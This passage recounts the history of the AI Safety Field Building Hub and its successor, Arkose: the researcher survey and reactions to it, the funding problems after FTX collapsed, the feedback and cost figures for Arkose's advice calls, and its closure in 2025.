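One reader suggested asking participants how much each item had changed their mind. That would bring back the problem Graham and Coppock described. Field used a better design, randomly assigning each participant one of four readings and asking them to rate their agreement with nine statements before and after reading it. One reading was the Russell piece from Gates and Burns's list. Another was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, so that group's shift could serve as a baseline for the others.

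Another reader objected that the survey rested on a "risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. They thought effective altruists gave machine learning researchers too little intellectual credit. Given how much money and effort the movement was putting into AI safety, they wanted more study of why knowledgeable people had different priorities. Gates referred them to the part of the talk about the interviewees' objections. Gates also said the disagreement was not suspicious, because the two groups probably had different goals, and a person with selfish aims could rationally work on AI even if the risk were high.

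That reply explains why someone might accept the arguments and keep building AI, but not why so many researchers thought the arguments were wrong. Some of the recurring criticisms were also about substance. A reader who asks for empirical evidence is saying that the case has not been made, and a more technical style would not answer them. To their credit, Gates and Burns had asked participants to engage critically with the material and published the written answers in full, so others could study the disagreements.

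### The effect on the participants

In the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates also judged that eight of the 28 participants seemed interested in AI alignment after the survey, two of them highly and six "pretty interested". Two others seemed actively aggravated. Gates called the ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before going further. They also said the Hub would probably have started scaling up if the pilot had gone better and the funding had lasted.

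The eight interested participants outnumbered the two aggravated ones, but Gates did not report how interested the eight had been beforehand, so the reading may have had little to do with some of their interest. The aggravation is also more worrying at scale. At the same rates, surveying 1,000 researchers would leave about 290 interested and 70 annoyed, and the Hub was also trying to improve alignment's standing among those researchers' colleagues. With only 28 participants, the true share of aggravated people could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%.

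## Funding, closure and the successor Arkose

The Hub ran out of money before it could try a better version of the survey. In the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates listed the Hub's funders as the FTX Future Fund, Stanford University, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, but gave no amounts.

One of these funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, did publish a figure, but for a grant that predates the Hub. *April 2023*, its report on 16 months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $9,900 to Gates in February 2022 for "a study on AI researchers' perceptions of safety". That study was the interview series, so the grant comes to about $100 per interview. It may be the support Gates meant, since most of what the Hub published came out of the interviews. The report lists no separate grant for the Hub, although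 52 grantees asked the fund not to publicise theirs.

### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the staff expected many promised grants to go unpaid. Grants already paid were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's estate can demand recent payments back (a clawback). *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, a post written for grantees, warned that the estate would probably ask them to return some or all of the money they had received since about 11 August, two weeks after Gates announced the Hub.

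Gates updated the *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* post on 31 October to say they were still looking for people. On 12 November they added that they had stopped hiring because of the new funding situation. Work on existing projects continued until Gates closed the Hub on 1 February 2023, with the Future Fund money nearly spent.

The Hub was fairly lucky, since it seems to have already received enough of its grant to finish the work it had started. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described university researchers who never received promised money and others who were trying to repay grants before a court ordered them to. Gates mentioned being confused about clawbacks but did not say whether anyone had asked the Hub to return money. The estate eventually collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according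 to *FTX Examiner Report*. The two-year deadline for new claims has since passed, and according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, most grantees who had not been sued by then should be safe.

### What Gates wanted to change anyway

The Hub never grew, and closed when it did, because FTX collapsed. But Gates also reported failing at two of its main aims, for reasons that had little to do with FTX.

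The first was taking on projects that other people suggested. Gates rarely wanted to do these more than what they were already planning. They were also busy, and knew few people they would happily hand a whole project to. They matched only one or two suggestions with someone ready to carry them out.

The second was mentoring newcomers to field building. Gates found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful, and preferred to work with a couple of people whose skills and views were close to their own. Gates ended up working mostly with near-equals, or with people they were assessing rather than teaching.

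Gates also found field building draining, especially when thinking about whether it was having an impact. They had tried many changes to make the work sustainable before FTX failed, and by the end they had settled into a routine they enjoyed. They planned to restart with a smaller team and no public call for projects or trainees. They also planned to take a new name, probably Arkose, to leave the more ambitious one for other groups.

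The Hub would probably have narrowed even if FTX had survived, because Gates had found that they did not want to provide the mentoring and ready-made projects that the July announcement had promised. The outreach to researchers might well have continued and grown.

Gates did no formal impact assessment. They thought such assessments were a good idea, but described themselves as "basically too lazy to do one or figure out how". So they never published the count of new safety researchers that was meant to be their safeguard. In the retrospective they still named this as the result they were looking for, but gave only the questionnaire figures instead.

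Other funders were also becoming stricter. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such projects overall. They estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard.

### Arkose and its calls

Gates planned to apply to Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the area, and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The latter application succeeded, and the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $683,000 for Arkose. Six advisers took part in that round on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The fund's process is designed to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them quite like, so the grant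 does not show broad agreement about Arkose's merits.

In the retrospective, Gates had leaned towards surveys because they scale well, and was less sure about interviews. Arkose's main service nevertheless became one-on-one calls, which began in December 2023. *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* invited professors, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers to request a conversation of 30 to 45 minutes. Arkose described them as mid-career, though the group, like the interview series, included many people who had not finished a doctorate or did not need one. The team was Gates and two operations staff, Zach Thomas and Audra Zook.

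A call usually began with the case for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI. The caller then related current safety research to the person's own field and went through suitable jobs, grants or training. People who already had plans got feedback on them. If research interests matched, Arkose could introduce the person to one of about 40 experts who had agreed to advise. Afterwards, it offered to check on any goals the person had set.

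This was much closer to practical advice than Gates's interviews had been. It also fitted Gates's conclusion from the interview data that field builders should offer researchers concrete problems near their existing work. With academics, Arkose found it useful to stress that AI safety is a serious field, with papers at the main conferences and funding available for projects. It often told professors about open grants. The Hub's theory of impact had called for this kind of support.

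In mid-2024 Gates left Arkose to become Head of Community at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, but stayed on as an adviser. Arkose announced Victoria Brook as its new executive director after 161 calls. Brook had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had worked for several small field-building groups.

The handover tested whether someone other than Gates could hold these conversations well, which the Hub had never done. In a later funding proposal, Arkose reported that 76% of the 38 people who gave feedback on a call with Brook said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% for Gates. With so few responses, Brook's true figure could be some 15 points below Gates's, or it could be above it. Arkose had also contacted its most promising leads first, which would have favoured Gates. The results are decent evidence that the skill can be passed on, at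 least to someone like Brook, who already knew the field and whose calls Gates had reviewed.

The response rate to cold emails inviting researchers to a call fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% under Brook. Arkose blamed weaker leads and the time difference, since Brook worked in Britain and American researchers had to book calls in their mornings. The sender's standing may also have mattered, because Gates had credited part of their own success to their position at Stanford.

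### What the calls achieved

By June 2025, Arkose had spoken to 311 professionals, for an average of 37 minutes. Only 4% of them had more than one call. Direct emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR led to 179 calls. Arkose sent 200 to 500 invitations a week, with an overall response rate of 2.3%. Gates's interview invitations had also drawn a response rate below 5%, even though they offered payment.

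At a 2.3% response rate, it would take about 7,800 invitations to produce 179 calls, even if every response led to a call. Arkose accordingly listed running out of people to contact as one of the main ways it could fail. It was considering reaching out to cybersecurity professionals and astrophysicists as well. It also did not want to grow quickly, because that might make AI safety look junior or inexpert to experienced people.

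The emails did reach newcomers. Arkose judged that 46% of the people on these calls had known nothing about AI safety beforehand and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. If those shares held for all 179 calls, about 127 people got their first proper introduction to the subject this way. Most of the remaining calls were with people who had applied on their own or come through organisations such as 80,000 Hours and MATS (formerly SERI MATS). They tended to know more already, so they were more likely to enter the field even without Arkose.

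Arkose's headline result was that 78% of people who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of the 311 people gave feedback, so about 126 (41%) are known to have said this. The share of all 311 who would have said so is at least 41% but probably below 78%, because people who found a call useful are more likely to give feedback.

The same uncertainty affects the cost. Arkose estimated that it could run for a year and hold at least 300 calls on $300,000, or about $1,000 a call. Dividing that cost by the two shares gives roughly $1,300 to $2,500 for each person who reported acceleration.

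The $1,000 was a forecast, though, and Arkose had been holding only about 200 calls a year. It received the $683,000 in mid-2023 and expected it to last until May or June 2025. If it had spent most of that money by the time it closed, the average over its lifetime was closer to $2,000 a call, including the cost of setting up the organisation and running its website.

| If people who gave no feedback... | Number accelerated | Cost per person at $1,000 a call | Cost per person at $2,000 a call |
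|---|---|---|---|
| would have said yes as often as the others | 243 | $1,300 | $2,600 |
| would all have said no | 126 | $2,500 | $4,900 |

Even the highest of these figures would be cheap for a new alignment researcher, but most people reported a much smaller effect. Among the first 86 to give feedback, 62% reported an acceleration of up to three months and 14% reported three to twelve months. Three people reported a significant change of trajectory, and that number was the same when Arkose had feedback from 115 people.

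Arkose considered a speed-up of one to three months a great outcome for someone as senior as a professor. That may be right if the person goes on to do important research. The answer is harder to interpret when it comes from someone who knew nothing about AI safety an hour earlier and had no existing plans that could be sped up.

The ratings were also self-reported, which was a weakness of Gates's follow-up question about beliefs too. That question at least came months after the interviews, whereas most of the ratings were given straight after the call.

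Arkose sent a second form after six months to find out what people had done since their calls. Of the first 12 people to reply, five had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. The sample is small, and people with something to report were probably the most likely to reply. Arkose also asked 14 people about the experts it had introduced them to. Nine had spoken to the expert within six weeks, and all nine found the connection valuable or extremely valuable.

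Another 114 people set goals that Arkose would check on. Setting a goal takes a little more commitment than giving a good rating, but the figure does not show how many people followed through. When a reader asked whether Arkose tracked career changes and publications, Arkose answered that privacy made it hard to share specific successes publicly. Funders could ask for more, including summaries of especially good and bad calls.

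### The second closure

In 2025, with its money running out, Arkose appealed to the public for $200,000. Together with what it had left, this would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Reaching 800 depended on hiring a specialist to hold the calls, and Arkose was unsure it could find one, because people who understood the safety literature well enough were in high demand. One person offered $8,000 if the appeal came close to its target.

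Arkose closed in June 2025. Over the previous year, it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field building and several minor ones. Several funders had told Arkose that it was just below their bar for funding. It did not want to remake its programme to please funders who had given it little or no feedback.

The two accounts are compatible, since a funder can tell an applicant that it came close without explaining what was missing. When asked why the positive survey results had not persuaded funders, Arkose said it had often received no feedback. It suggested that funders might worry that poor outreach would put senior people off AI safety, but stressed that this was a guess and that there were probably several reasons.

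Gates had worried about the same thing in 2022, and Arkose knew of some people who had found its calls actively unhelpful, though it thought they were rare. But at least one funder had supported outreach to senior researchers. In February 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, where about 20 alignment researchers would meet a similar number of Japanese AI researchers, many of whom led laboratories or held other senior posts. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the grant, wanted to see more outreach to very talented groups in Asia. Parikh had serious reservations about the company organising the workshop, but not about the guests' seniority.

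A simpler explanation is that Arkose had too little evidence of its impact to justify the cost. In its own list of ways it could fail, it had written that changing research direction in mid-career might be too much to ask of people after one conversation. By 2025 it had a year and a half of encouraging ratings but had published very little to show that the calls produced new safety researchers. A funder comparing it with a training programme could see what that programme's graduates had gone on to do.

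Money for field building was still available. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1.04 million that January to ARENA, which trains people in machine learning engineering for alignment work. Good Ventures later recorded a grant of about $955,000 over two years to ML4Good, which runs in-person bootcamps for early-career professionals. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended both grants, each several times what Arkose had asked for. These programmes differ from Arkose in length and content as well as audience, so the grants do not show that funders were avoiding senior people. The Long-Term Future Fund no longer accepts applications, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to a new Transformative AI Fund.

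Arkose approached established researchers who had not asked for help and offered them individual advice, which neither ARENA nor ML4Good does. One reader of the closing notice knew of no other organisation that did this. The nearest alternative was the advice calls at 80,000 Hours, which Arkose had compared to its own, but those are for people who already want to change what they work on. Arkose left its lists of papers, jobs and funding online but warned that it would update them less often, and Brook offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try something similar.
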